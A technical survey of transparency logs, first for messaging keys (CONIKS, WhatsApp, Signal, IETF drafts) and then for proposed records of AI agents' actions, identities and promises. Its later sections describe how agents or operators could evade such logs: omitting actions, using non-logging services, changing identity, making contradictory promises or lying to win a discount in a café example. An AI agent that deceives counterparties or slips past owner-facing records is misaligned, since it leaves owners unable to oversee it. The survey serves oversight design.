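A log built like the ones for certificates would suit messaging badly. If Bob wants to write to Alice, an inclusion proof shows him that a key for Alice is in the log, but not whether a newer key has replaced it. To check that in a plain list, he would have to read every later entry. Alice would have to read every entry to find keys she did not create, and WhatsApp handles tens of thousands of key changes a minute. Domain owners can pay a monitor to do this, but Melara, Blankstein and colleagues (2015), in *CONIKS*, doubted that anyone would do it free for individuals. A readable list would also publish every user's name or phone number.

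CONIKS therefore stores the keys in a map, a tree in which each name has only one possible position. Each name gets an index, a long string of bits that gives directions from the root: left for 0, right for 1. A branch divides only as far as it must to separate the users in it. Here are four users, with their indexes cut to three bits:

```
                     root
                 0 /      \ 1
                  /        \
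              0 /  \ 1   0 /  \ 1
             Bob  Alice Carol  Dan
             001   011   100   110
```

Each node is a hash of the two below it, as in a log, and the provider signs the root. To prove that Alice's key is in the map, the provider sends Bob her entry, the hash of the entry beside it and the hash of the right-hand branch. Bob's phone computes the root from these and compares it with the signed root.

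The map can also prove that a name is absent. Suppose Erin's index would be 101. Her directions, right and then left, lead to the entry for 100. If Erin also had an entry, that branch would divide again to separate the two. To prove that Erin has no key, the provider sends the entry for 100 and the hashes that link it to the root. Each name has only one place in the map, so the provider can't show Bob and Alice different keys for Alice unless it signs two different maps.

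### How the map hides names

The proof about Erin tells a stranger that somebody has the index 100. If the index were an ordinary hash, the stranger could guess the name behind it, as with the hashed names proposed for certificates. Providers therefore compute the index with a verifiable random function. The calculation needs a private key, so only the provider can turn a name into an index. It also produces a proof, which anyone can check with the matching public key, that the index is the right one for that name. The function must give each name exactly one valid index. Otherwise the provider could put a false key for Alice at one index, send Bob there, and show Alice the other. (CONIKS first used a slightly weaker function of the same kind.)

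The entry contains only a commitment, which is a hash of the name, the key and a random value. When Bob looks up Alice, the provider gives him the key and the random value, and his phone checks that they produce the hash. Other people may receive the same hash as part of their own proofs, but they learn nothing from it. The provider can also add fake entries to hide how many users it has.

Commitments help providers comply with privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. McMillion (2026, *Key Transparency Architecture*) explains that a provider can delete the key and the random value immediately, and then nobody can recover the key from the hash. The provider has to keep the index until users no longer need older versions of the map for their proofs.

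### Keeping every version of a key

Maps are easy to search, but no short proof shows that a new map still contains everything in the old one. A provider could replace Alice's key with a false one, let Bob use it, and restore the real key before Alice looked. In CONIKS, each user's app guards against this by checking its owner's entry in every version of the map. Melara and colleagues estimated that an app would download 17.6 kilobytes a day if the provider had about four billion users and published a new version about once an hour. Their prototype server took 2.6 seconds to add 1,000 entries to a map of 10 million.

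According to *Auditing Key Transparency*, slides by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, engineers at Cloudflare and WhatsApp, two later designs made the idea practical for the largest services: SEEMless, first published in 2018, introduced a new data structure, and Parakeet made it work at scale. In these systems, the provider adds each new key as a separate entry with the next version number and keeps the old one. Swapping a key and then swapping it back therefore leaves two extra versions for the owner to find.

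The IETF is drafting a standard that combines a map with an ordinary log. McMillion and Linker (2026), in *Key Transparency Protocol*, describe the parts:

1. The provider adds each new key to the map under the user's name and a version number.
2. It adds the map's new root hash, with the time, to a log. Consistency proofs show that the log only grows.
3. A user who looks up a name checks that the answer comes from a map whose root is in the log.

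Bob's phone still has to work out which version is newest. If the newest is version 6, the provider proves that versions 0, 1 and 3 exist and 7 does not, and then that 5 and 6 exist. Every phone expects the same pattern of lookups, so the provider could not use the same map to prove a different newest version to anyone.

Signal adapted an earlier draft. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) compares the log to a ledger and each version of the map to an index for the ledger. A search through a billion ledger pages examines at most 30. Bob's and Alice's phones search in the same fixed order, so Alice's phone needs to check only the pages that Bob's would consult.

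### What auditors can see and what only the owner knows

An outside auditor receives the changes in every new version of the map. Under the IETF draft, the auditor checks that each added entry was absent before, computes the old root and compares it with its own record, then computes the new root and signs it. Auditors work with indexes and commitments, so they learn how many changes there were and roughly when, but not whose keys changed. They also can't distinguish real changes from fake ones that the provider added as padding.

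Auditors can't recognise a false key. If the provider adds one for a user, Alice, in the proper way, the auditor sees a valid change, just as it would if she had bought a new phone. Alice's own devices can detect the false key because they created the real ones. Unlike most certificate monitors, a messaging app already has the record needed for comparison, so it can check the provider's map of users to keys without asking the user.

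| What the provider does | Who can notice | What evidence there is |
|---|---|---|
| Removes or alters an old entry | An auditor, or a user who saved an earlier checkpoint | The provider's own signatures |
| Shows two people different maps | Anyone who compares their checkpoints | Two conflicting signatures |
| Adds a false key for Alice | Alice's devices | Alice's word against the provider's |

The attack in the last row matters most and leaves the weakest evidence. People lose their phones, so providers have to accept new keys from users who no longer have their old ones. A provider that planted a key can therefore claim that Alice asked for it. Melara and colleagues proposed a strict setting in which the old key must sign the new one. Bob's phone would then reject a planted key, but Alice would permanently lose her username if she lost her key. Their prototype did not yet support key changes.

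The identifier under which a log lists keys matters as much as the cryptography. McMillion gives the example of a service that lists keys by internal account number while its users search by username. The server translates usernames into account numbers, so it could answer a search for Alice with the number of an account it controls. The log would be correct, but users would be no safer than without it.

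### WhatsApp and Messenger

WhatsApp announced its map in April 2023. It publishes a new version of the map for each batch of key changes. According to Meta's announcement, the app checks a contact's key when the user opens the page that shows the security code. The announcement does not mention the app routinely checking the user's own entry.

Cloudflare began auditing the map publicly in September 2024. Meunier and Galicer describe two services in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. The first signs each new version as it arrives, after checking that its number follows the last one and that nobody has submitted a different version under the same number. The second, which is slower, then checks that the changes to the tree were valid. The proofs are public, and anyone can repeat the checks with Cloudflare's program. Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor*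 leaves it to a log's operator to pass the signatures on to users.

Facebook Messenger followed in November 2025 with the same software and the same auditor. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) reports a new version about every two minutes, each with hundreds of thousands of new keys, because every device a person logs in on has its own key. The check covers conversations between two people.

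Apple and the encrypted email company Proton launched key transparency logs in 2023, according to Galicer and colleagues. Apple's check for iMessage is optional. The Verge reported in *Apple claims a new iMessage can alert you* (2022) that Apple designed it for "users who face extraordinary digital threats".

### Signal

Signal launched its version of key transparency on 11 August 2026. The app regularly and automatically looks up the user's phone number and username in the log. It checks a contact only when the user opens that person's safety number (Signal's name for the security code) and taps a button.

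The app accepts the log only if three auditors have signed it within the past seven days. Signal, Cloudflare and the security company Trail of Bits each run one. Trail of Bits (2026) wrote its auditor without using Signal's code and takes no payment. Signal could maintain a split view for long only if all three colluded or lost control of their keys. However, any one of them could disable the feature for everybody by failing to sign for a week.

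Trail of Bits calculated that the seven-day allowance would also let a malicious server show a user a false version of the log for up to a week before the app began to warn them. In that time an attacker could read many of the victim's messages, but the attack would leave signed evidence on the victim's phone.

Many chats fall outside the check because it needs the contact's phone number, and Signal lets people hide their numbers and connect by username. The check also doesn't protect against somebody who takes over Alice's whole account, because the new keys then belong to that account.

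### The IETF draft

The IETF's key transparency working group has one document on the general architecture and another on the protocol. In mid-2026, the group's status page, *Key Transparency (keytrans)*, showed that it had agreed on the architecture, while the protocol was still a working document. Both had new drafts at the start of November.

Two of the three arrangements that the architecture allows involve outside parties. A provider can run the log and have outsiders audit it, as Signal and WhatsApp do, or it can have another company run the log and sign each new key itself. McMillion recommends the second arrangement for services that people use through a web page, because the browser may not keep the records that the checks need. If several outside parties share either job, a majority must sign, to prevent split views.

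In the last arrangement, which McMillion calls contact monitoring, the provider runs the log alone and users do more of the checking. If Bob's phone receives a very recent key for Alice, it checks the log again later to make sure the key stays there long enough for Alice's phone to see it. The phones must also check for split views, either by comparing checkpoints with each other, for example by scanning a code, or by asking the log for its latest checkpoint over an anonymous connection. A log that keeps different versions for different users will probably show someone the wrong one if it can't identify who is asking. Comparing checkpoints in person works only if the comparisons eventually link all the users, because a provider could show different maps to groups that never meet.

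The IETF draft has no counterpart to the signed certificate timestamp. CONIKS let a provider issue a signed promise to include a key in the next version of the map, but the IETF's log adds the key and returns proof of its inclusion immediately.

### What detection depends on

To detect a false key, the owner's device has to come online often enough and remember what it saw. McMillion and Linker warn that a user who stays offline longer than the log keeps old entries may never learn of one. A device that stores nothing between visits is hardly better protected than one that only checks the provider's signature. Users also need a way to communicate that the provider can't block or divide, such as an auditor's signature, an anonymous connection or a friend.

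The user must then act on the alarm, and Signal has made that hard. Trail of Bits reports that if the app finds an unexpected key in its owner's entry, it shows the message "Automatic Key Verification is currently unavailable for your device". The same message appears when the app can't verify the log, and the feature can be unavailable for harmless reasons such as a wrong clock. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* tells users that a missing or changing status does not indicate a compromised chat. Users who believe this will ignore a real attack along with the faults. Signal does advise them to compare safety numbers when the check is unavailable, which would expose a false key, but the feature was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

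Bob's phone has a similar problem. If Alice's key in the log differs from the one he received earlier, she has most likely changed phones. Yen advises Bob to check with her through another channel.

The provider also writes the app that makes all these checks, so a doctored copy could report success regardless of what the log contained. Logs of software updates address that risk. Since 2022, Cloudflare has held a hash of the published code for WhatsApp's web version, and a browser extension checks the code running in the user's browser against that hash.

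Galicer and colleagues described the faults in WhatsApp's log up to March 2025. The log is meant to publish a new version every 30 seconds. In some incidents, publication stalled and the backlog grew until the proofs were six times their normal size, more than Cloudflare had planned for. The log was not corrupted, and Cloudflare resumed signing once the incidents were over.

The plan for a corrupted WhatsApp log is to restore a backup or start again from the last good state, or from nothing, then arrange a new log with the auditor and release a new version of WhatsApp. Unlike a certificate authority, which can switch to another log, a messaging service has a single map for all its users. Galicer and colleagues also explained that few organisations audit these maps because few people have the expertise, the designs differ, and the largest maps take a lot of resources to check.

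Testing so far has covered the code and its performance. Meta hired the security company NCC Group in August 2023 to review the software behind WhatsApp's map, and three consultants spent two weeks on it, according to *Public Report* (Bakos Lang, 2023). Neither that review nor the measurements of CONIKS tested what people do when a warning appears. Meta, Signal and their auditors describe no case in which the checks caught a false key, and Signal's checks had been running for less than four months by early December 2026.

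## Proposed public logs for the actions and commitments of AI agents

Owners of AI agents often have no record of their agents' actions that they can check the way a messaging app checks its user's entry in a key log. An agent may make thousands of calls to other companies' services, and its owner usually learns about them from monitoring software inside the agent or on the servers of the company that runs it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) points out that anyone who takes over the agent can falsify the monitoring records. In 2025 and 2026, engineers proposed signed records as a remedy, and some of the proposals include public logs. Most of the proposals are still designs or prototypes.

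### Three places to put the signing key

The platform an agent runs on, a gateway its calls pass through, or the service that answers a call could sign the record of that call.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that collects an agent's calls to models and tools into one package, signs and timestamps the package on the platform's side, and enters it in an append-only log. In tests, the system detected all three kinds of tampering tried. It captured every expected call to a model or tool server, but only about 65 per cent of all the evidence the test scenarios required, because it doesn't yet record some kinds of event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that whoever holds the key can sign a false package and that no later check will reveal it, so if the operator holds the key, the owner still has to trust the operator.

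A gateway sits between the agent and the services it calls, and can block a call that breaks its rules. *Acta Signed Receipts* (Farley, 2026) specifies a format for signed records of a gateway's decisions. According to Figuera, Farley's accompanying program is a proxy that signs for whoever runs it. Keeping the signing key out of the agent helps if somebody hijacks the agent, but the proxy's operator can still omit or invent records. Farley's format doesn't use a transparency log, but AgentROA, a similar proposal by Joseph Michalak, would send the gateway's records to one.

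The service that receives the call is the only one of the three that the operator doesn't normally control. Signet, a project by William Hou, already lets a tool server sign a receipt for its response, but it has no public log. Sello, Figuera's own design, adds the log and encrypts the receipts. Figuera's comparison table lists Signet as lacking signing by the called service, although the accompanying text describes that feature. Sello is therefore new mostly in combining service-signed receipts with encryption and a public log.

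### How Sello works

Figuera assumed an attacker who controls the agent and all of its operator's systems, can read the whole log and can submit junk to it. The attacker doesn't have the services' signing keys or the owner's decryption key, and at least one service the agent calls is honest. The protocol then works as follows:

1. The agent calls a service and presents an access token, a signed credential that authorises it. The token contains the owner's public encryption key.
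2. The service verifies the token issuer's signature, then carries out the request or refuses it.
3. It fills in a receipt and encrypts it with the owner's key.
4. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own key and sends it to a log that the token names.
5. The log adds the receipt and returns an inclusion proof.
6. Later, the owner hashes the token and asks the log for every receipt that carries this hash.
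7. For each receipt, the owner checks the proof against a cosigned checkpoint, looks up the service's key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents.

| Only the owner can read | Anyone can read |
|---|---|
| Agent's identifier, derived from the token | Identifier of the service's signing key |
| Type of action | Hash of the token |
| Hash of the input | Address of the log |
| Hash of the output | Signature algorithm |
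| Result (success, error or denied) | Version of the protocol |
| Time, according to the service | |

Services can add further encrypted fields. Without them, the owner learns that a call took place but must get the input from another source to see what the agent asked for.

The token contains the owner's encryption key because most services know nothing about the agent's owner, and a hijacked agent could give them a false key. The issuer's signature covers the key in the token, so the agent can't replace it. However, Figuera states no assumption about the issuer. An operator that issued tokens to its own agents could insert its own encryption key, and the owner couldn't read the receipts. The owner can also look up receipts only for tokens they have a copy of, so they wouldn't find calls made with any other credential.

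Someone who steals a service's signing key can sign false receipts with any date. Owners therefore go by the time the log added a receipt, and reject the receipt if that time is at or after the key's revocation time in the registry. Figuera knew of no existing log deployment with such a rule, but Google uses SCTs in a similar way when it distrusts a CA. False receipts that the thief logs before revocation still pass. Figuera's reference log is Sigstore's Rekor, whose second version no longer signs the time when it adds an entry and has no search index, so Sello would need other services for both.

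Figuera timed the cryptography on an Apple M2 laptop and found a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. A signed receipt takes 467 bytes regardless of the size of the request. The tests used a stand-in log inside the same program, so they leave out the time a real log would take. Figuera suggested that a service could answer the agent at once and log the receipt afterwards. The agent would then have its answer before any public record existed, and a service that crashed in between might never create one.

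### What Sello misses

An agent produces no receipt when it deletes files on its own machine or calls a service that doesn't take part, so its owner can't distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. Figuera suggested that certain services issue "heartbeat" receipts at regular intervals, so that a gap would be suspicious. But the operator could block the heartbeats, and they would not reveal calls to services outside the scheme.

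A service can also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services. If a purchase involves a shop and a bank, for example, a receipt from the shop alone should raise questions. This helps only when an action involves more than one participating service.

The log could also withhold receipts. Inclusion proofs don't show that it has returned all of the owner's receipts, and Sello has no counterpart to the maps used in key transparency. Figuera considered having the log sign a statement that its response is complete, having services send receipts to several logs, or having the owner download the entire log. Downloading the entire log would involve a lot of data, since a single service handling 1,000 calls a second would add about 86 million receipts, or 40 gigabytes, a day. The logs for the entire web gain roughly 120 million entries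 a day.

Even with encryption, anyone who holds the token can hash it and find all the receipts for it. Every service the agent calls receives the token, so each could see which other services the agent had used and how often. Figuera proposed private information retrieval, which researchers have considered for SCT auditing, but it would hide only the owner's queries, not the readable parts of the entries.

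The largest obstacle is that services have no reason to issue receipts, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero. Customers might come to pay more for services that issue them, or payment systems for agents could require a receipt before settling a payment. Figuera also hoped for regulation, because Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging. But as Zhang quotes it in the paper discussed next, the article requires only that a system "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events", so an operator could comply with a private log.

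### Logs on the owner's or operator's machine

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) considered agents that run on their owner's computer, where no outside company keeps records. Zhang's program, PunkGo, records the agent's actions on that machine in a Merkle tree. It checks each action the agent submits against the agent's permissions and a budget, adds it to the tree and returns its position and hash. The owner can require approval for certain actions. If the owner refuses one, the agent still loses 20 per cent of the action's cost from its budget, which discourages it from sending endless requests.

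On a desktop computer, PunkGo took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action and handled about 400 actions a second. An inclusion proof from a log of 10,000 entries was 448 bytes and took 19 milliseconds to produce, because the program first reads every hash in the log. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries as impractical. An owner whose agents performed 1,000 actions a day would reach 100,000 entries in 100 days.

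PunkGo records what the agent reports. An agent runs commands outside PunkGo and then submits hashes of their inputs and outputs, which PunkGo doesn't compare with anything. If the agent doesn't submit a command, the log has no entry for it. PunkGo also doesn't log attempts it rejects for exceeding the agent's permissions, although those might be the ones the owner most wants to see. Anyone with administrator rights can rebuild the tree, just as DigiNotar's intruder could alter database records on the CA's servers. PunkGo can export signed checkpoints, but Zhang has not yet arranged for anyone outside to keep them.

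Two other proposals would publish commitments to a local log and keep its contents private. *Agent Flight Recorder*, by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), writes a hash covering each batch of events to a public blockchain. It added a median of 48 microseconds per event, and recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost $2.30. Somebody who broke into the agent's machine could not change earlier batches unnoticed, but could write false entries from then on. Bindschaedler and colleagues thought a transparency log might be cheaper and simpler where the parties had already agreed on an auditor, and recommended a blockchain for disputes between organisations that had not. They explicitly did not try to ensure that every action reached the recorder.

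*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes sending checkpoints to witnesses instead. The log's operator announces the longest interval between checkpoints, so witnesses can notice when one is missing. Mih acknowledges that this can't show that the entries are true, that the operator logged everything, or that the operator has no second log. The operator also chooses who sees the entries, so the public can't search them as Ayer searched the certificate logs.

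### The IETF's general standard

Much of the standards work builds on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) generalises Certificate Transparency to any signed statement about a product. The issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks it against its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed proof called a receipt. A SCITT receipt is therefore not itself a record of an agent's action.

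The service doesn't need to read the statement, which may be encrypted, so SCITT could hold records of agent actions without changes to its design. Birkholz and colleagues limited their document to software supply chains for simplicity but wrote that the design would also suit other kinds of supply chain. They did not cover how people discover new statements, which monitors of an agent log would need to know.

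SCITT is the only part of this work with formal standing. Its architecture went through an IETF working group and became a Proposed Standard in June 2026. By the group's meeting on 24 July, two supporting formats had also become standards and the protocol for submitting statements was awaiting publication (IETF, 2026). None of the drafts on AI agents had working-group status. Anyone can post a draft with the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless renewed. The group's chairs asked whether it should finish and wind down, take on new work under a revised charter, or keep a list of uses that others could build on.

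At the same meeting, Steven Mih reported on a hackathon in which seven parties tested agent records on SCITT software. In one test, two independent services logged the same Microsoft-signed statement, and both proofs verified. The tests showed that separate programs can read each other's records, but not that any company relies on those records.

Work on agent records may instead go to a new group, AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz drafted its charter, which Brooks (2026) reproduces in the email thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. The group would define common formats for recording who asked an agent to act, what it did and with whose permission. It would not set audit policies, and the charter doesn't call for public logs. Kühlewind's (2026) request for a first meeting, *Agent Use of Delegation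 and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, was at the "Proposed" stage on 28 May. In July, Mih's slides still described the group as awaiting its charter.

### Individual drafts on agent actions

Proposals for logging agent actions differ in how much they rely on an outside log. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) links each record to the previous one by a hash, and anyone with the records and the signer's public key can check them offline. That exposes changes by anyone except the signer, who could sign a new chain and present it as the original. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) uses a similar chain but registers records with a transparency service, so that the signer can't drop the latest ones or show people different histories. A later version, *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts*, has sections on what a receipt does not claim about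 the outside world and on the difference between signing an action and approving it.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an individual submission to the IETF, has the agent's operator sign the records and an independent custodian run the log. Mih's Agent Action Capsule, another individual submission, requires records of refused as well as permitted actions, because a record of a blocked call is evidence that the safeguard worked. PunkGo discards records of blocked calls.

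### Registries of agent identities

A log of actions is of little use if an agent can return under a new name. In *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol*, Hood (2026) proposes a log of agents' identities for AGTP, a protocol for agent communication. A "governance platform" issues each agent a signed founding document, whose hash becomes the agent's permanent identifier. The platform then logs each time it creates, suspends, reinstates, deprecates or revokes an agent.

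Hood stresses that agents can't forge their records because the platform signs them, but the platform also issues the identities, runs the log and is the only party allowed to add entries. Hood acknowledges that a dishonest platform could invent agents, backdate entries or show a split view, and leaves witnesses for a future version. One step in the draft is also circular. The log entry must contain the agent's identifier, which is a hash of the founding document, but the platform must put proof of the log entry into that document before computing the hash.

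The other identity proposal is already in use. *The Agent Record* (2026), an individual submission to the IETF whose author is listed only as "Maintainer", describes a registry with more than 600 agents. Agents prove control of a signing key, and the registry logs every later key change. The registry signs a checkpoint every five minutes. Witnesses cosign each checkpoint and publish their signatures where the registry can't alter them. The registry must also state who holds each key, because a signature means less if the platform holds the agent's key.

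An agent can also log a hash of its stored memory and check the memory against that hash when it next starts. A match shows that nobody has changed the memory since, but the memory may have been false from the start. Agents can publish signed claims about one another, and disputes appear as new entries next to the original claim. Under the proposal, registries may not turn the claims into reputation scores.

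| Draft | What it records | Who keeps the log | When this version lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirdag | Agent actions | An independent custodian | 15 October 2026 |
| Hood | Agent identities | The platform that issues them | 27 November 2026 |
| Farley | Access decisions | Nobody | 30 December 2026 |
| *The Agent Record* | Keys, memory hashes and claims | A registry, with witnesses | 13 February 2027 |
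| Toraman | Agent actions | Any SCITT service | 16 February 2027 |
| Sahu | Agent actions | Nobody | 17 February 2027 |
| Mih (CLL) | Hashes of any records | The producer, with witnesses | 4 March 2027 |

### Promises published in advance

A commitment log would hold promises that an agent or its owner makes before acting, so that everyone who deals with the agent sees the same promises. Very little work exists on such logs. None of the proposals described here offers one, although a few include parts of one.

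Hood leaves declarations of intent out of the AGTP log and refers to a separate draft, IDP, for them. Under IDP, an agent declares what it is about to do in a tamper-evident log before its operator's rules decide whether to allow it. Because the declaration is logged first, no one can invent a harmless intention afterwards. The declaration helps an auditor reconstruct one action, but it isn't a commitment to the agent's customers.

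In the hackathon, agents from two directories negotiated contracts and logged sealed records that identified both parties. Anyone could confirm that a record was in the log. This makes it hard for either party to produce a different contract later, but Mih did not describe how a third agent could look up what the two had promised to others.

*The Agent Record* describes one commitment that has a consequence: an agent can log in advance who may recover its identity if it loses its keys. If the agent has not done so, the registry must refuse to assign the identity to a new key, because otherwise anyone could claim to be the agent.

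Extending this to ordinary promises would take more than an inclusion proof. Suppose a selling agent promises each buyer the lowest price it will offer anyone, and logs a different version of the promise for each. Every buyer receives a valid proof from the same cosigned log, and witnesses have no reason to object. A buyer could discover this only by seeing all the seller's promises. The log would therefore need a way to prove that its list of an agent's promises was complete, such as the maps messaging services use for keys. There would also have to be a way to stop the seller from starting again under another identity.

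## What would count as a wrong entry in an agent log, and which parts of the design carry over

Certificate logs are useful because a domain's owner can recognize an entry that should not exist. Any reader could likewise spot the mistake if a selling agent logged two versions of its lowest-price promise. Most agent records are harder to judge. For example, a logged purchase of 40 kilograms of flour could reflect good service, a misread instruction or a theft.

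### Stating what an entry claims

The engineers behind Google's log software, Trillian, met this problem when other projects borrowed from Certificate Transparency. Designers copied its parts, and small differences in who did what, or why, could undermine the security of the copy, according to Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth*. The engineers' remedy was to describe each system from scratch using four roles, which Trillian's *Claimant Model* defines:

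- The claimant makes a claim and signs it.
- The believer relies on the claim to take an action that would be a mistake if the claim were false.
- The verifier can find out whether the claim is true.
- The arbiter learns of false claims and protects believers from whoever made them.

A certificate is a CA's claim that it is authorised to certify a certain key for a certain domain. The browser believes this claim and opens the connection. Only the domain's owner can check the claim, and if it is false, the browser maker can remove the CA from its list of trusted CAs. The owner can't check a certificate without knowing that it exists, so the log lets the owner see the certificates that browsers rely on. Sigsum's *Use-case specific claimant models* states the general requirement that verifiers must see the same signed statements as believers.

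A claim also has to be falsifiable, meaning that somebody could show it to be false. The Sigsum project describes its log as a way to check "falsifiable claims", such as a publisher's claim that everyone gets the same program. The Trillian project adds that a reader must be able to work out the claim from the signed statement alone. Sello's receipts, with only their standard fields, don't meet this requirement because they hold hashes of the agent's request and the service's answer instead of the text.

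One entry can contain several claims, each with a different verifier. Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* describes an imaginary phone maker that logs its software updates. The phone's updater can look for two updates with the same version number. Only the manufacturer can recognise an update it never made, and a security company is needed to find malware.

### Five kinds of wrong entry, from most to least checkable

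Contradictory promises would be one kind of error that a reader could spot without outside knowledge, just as a reader of Go's log can spot two hashes for one module version. An agent log would need entries as regular as Go's, with each promise logged alongside its maker, subject, terms and start and end dates. A program could then flag any two promises with the same maker and subject, overlapping dates and different terms. Because the maker would have signed both, its only excuse would be that someone had stolen its key. The format would also have to allow for honest changes, for instance by letting a seller end one promise before making the next.

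A log entry can be wrong because it records a promise that was not kept by its due date. Trillian treats a log's SCT as a promise of this kind, and anyone who holds the SCT can check it once the merge delay has passed. An agent's promise to publish a report by 1 March is just as easy to check. If the agent promises to deliver flour by 1 March, only the buyer and seller know whether the flour arrived, and they may disagree. A promise never to resell customer data has no due date, and only a leak would expose a breach.

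A log entry could count as wrong if it records an action that a machine-readable permission doesn't allow. An owner could sign a permission that lists approved suppliers, maximum amounts and an expiry date. Anyone who has both the action and the version of the permission that applied at the time can compare them. Domain owners already publish something similar, a DNS record called CAA that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for the domain. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) argues that outsiders can't check whether CAs obey these records, because the CAs don't publish the records they found when they looked them up. An agent log would have the same weakness unless it recorded the permission, or a hash of it, with each action.

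One kind of wrong entry records **an action the owner did not order**. Only the owner can recognise it, just as only a domain owner can recognise a certificate they did not order. But a domain owner can count the certificates they ordered, whereas an agent's owner may have asked for an outcome, such as keeping the kitchen stocked. The more an owner delegates, the fewer actions they can say they did not order. Outsiders would also have to take the owner's word, and an owner who regrets a purchase has a reason to deny having wanted it.

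An agent might act lawfully but still cause harm or deceive someone, for example by misleading a customer through omission or buying up a scarce medicine. The log entry would be accurate, and the action would be within the agent's permission. Trillian allows for claims whose truth is a matter of confidence that shifts with new evidence, such as those from a security company's search for malware. For agents, somebody would first have to break "the agent behaves decently" into narrower claims that could turn out false, such as that the agent told the customer it was a program, or that the item was in stock at the quoted price. Readers would also need the text of the message, since a hash only lets them confirm a copy that somebody else has kept.

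### A purchasing agent with a spending limit

Suppose a café gives its agent signed permission to spend up to €500 an order and €2,000 a month with approved suppliers. Each supplier checks the permission and logs a signed receipt that includes the amount and is encrypted for the café. The agent's promises go into a log that anyone can read.

| What the agent does | What the café can detect | What the supplier can detect | What a stranger can detect |
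|---|---|---|---|
| Orders €620 of flour | The excess, from the receipt | The excess, before accepting the order | That a receipt exists |
| Places orders of €450 with five suppliers in one month | The total of €2,250, if it gets all five receipts | Nothing wrong, since each supplier sees one order | Five receipts under one permission, without amounts |
| Sends €300 of coffee to somebody else's address | The order, if it checks its receipts against its deliveries | Nothing wrong | That a receipt exists |
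| Promises two suppliers that it will buy flour only from them | The contradiction | The contradiction | The contradiction |
| Wins a discount by inventing a rival's offer | The lie, if it has the message and knows the real offers | The lie, if it asks the rival | That a receipt exists |
| Buys from a supplier that issues no receipts | The payment, on its bank statement | Nothing wrong, unless it checks the permission | Nothing |

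The log adds little for the €620 order, because the supplier can compare the amount with the limit and refuse the order. Trillian's model excludes claims that the believer can easily check for itself. The receipt matters only if the supplier ignores the limit, because it is then evidence against the supplier.

No supplier can see that the agent has passed the monthly limit. The café's bank could, and a payment card capped at €2,000 would stop the overspending without a log. The coffee order is a better case for logging, because the supplier and the bank both see a valid purchase within the limits. The café can catch the problem only by comparing receipts with deliveries, which is tedious, and many domain owners neglected the equivalent checks for certificates.

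Outsiders can help catch only the contradictory promises. They could also catch both kinds of overspending if the café published the agent's spending permission and every amount spent, but competitors would then learn the café's suppliers and budget. Certificate logs exposed host names in much the same way.

### Publishing the evidence behind an entry

Outsiders can see a certificate but not the check that led to it. According to the Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together*, the CA looks for the applicant's random value from its own servers and records that the check succeeded. The whole process can take less than a second. If someone later finds a bug in the CA's checking software, nobody can establish which of its past checks were sound, and the CA often has to revoke certificates in bulk.

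Google wants to explore "reproducible" domain control validation (DCV), in which the proof of control stays public so that anyone can repeat the check later. It has not set a timetable or settled how this would work. In its February 2026 plan for quantum-resistant certificates, Google imagined independent "DCV Monitors" that would repeat the checks, and suggested that such continuous monitoring could replace CAs' annual audits.

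Let's Encrypt's *DNS PERSIST 01* (2026) describes a new method that leaves evidence in place through a standing DNS record. The record names the CA and the customer's account with it, and may include an expiry date. The CA/Browser Forum approved the method unanimously in October 2025. While the record stands, an outsider can look it up and see which account the domain has authorised. A drawback is that outsiders can also link domains that list the same account.

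A public record can still be false. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* argues that even if certificate authorities published the DNS records they relied on, nobody could rule out forgery unless the records were themselves signed using DNSSEC, a DNS extension.

An attacker may also control the evidence. Around the end of September 2026, attackers compromised the national domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa (.gh, .sl and .as). They changed DNS records and obtained certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations. *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (Google, 2026) says there is no reason to think the CAs did anything wrong. A monitor repeating the CAs' checks during the attack would have reached the same wrong answer. Google blocked the attackers' certificates for its own domains in Chrome, then searched the certificate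 logs for other victims and blocked those certificates too.

For agents, the equivalent would be to publish the permission and the request that the service relied on. Anyone could then repeat the service's check and catch a supplier that had accepted the €620 order. If a thief had used the café's signing key to sign a broader permission, the check would pass, and only the café could object.

### Forced logging without a browser

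Browsers made certificate logging work by refusing certificates that lacked proof of logging, and a few companies make nearly all browsers. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) shows how much power this gives those companies. It announced on 3 December that Google plans for Chrome to stop trusting P-256 CA keys, a common type, from 15 March 2027. Sites whose certificates depend on such a key have just over three months to replace those certificates, or their visitors will see a full-page warning.

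A service that receives an agent's request is in the same position as a browser in Certificate Transparency, because it can accept or refuse the request. But no company sets the rules for all services, and a service that turns away unlogged agents loses sales to competitors that accept them. Similarly, Sigsum's *Claimant model* names no official arbiter for publishers' signatures and relies on the damage that a false claim does to a publisher's reputation.

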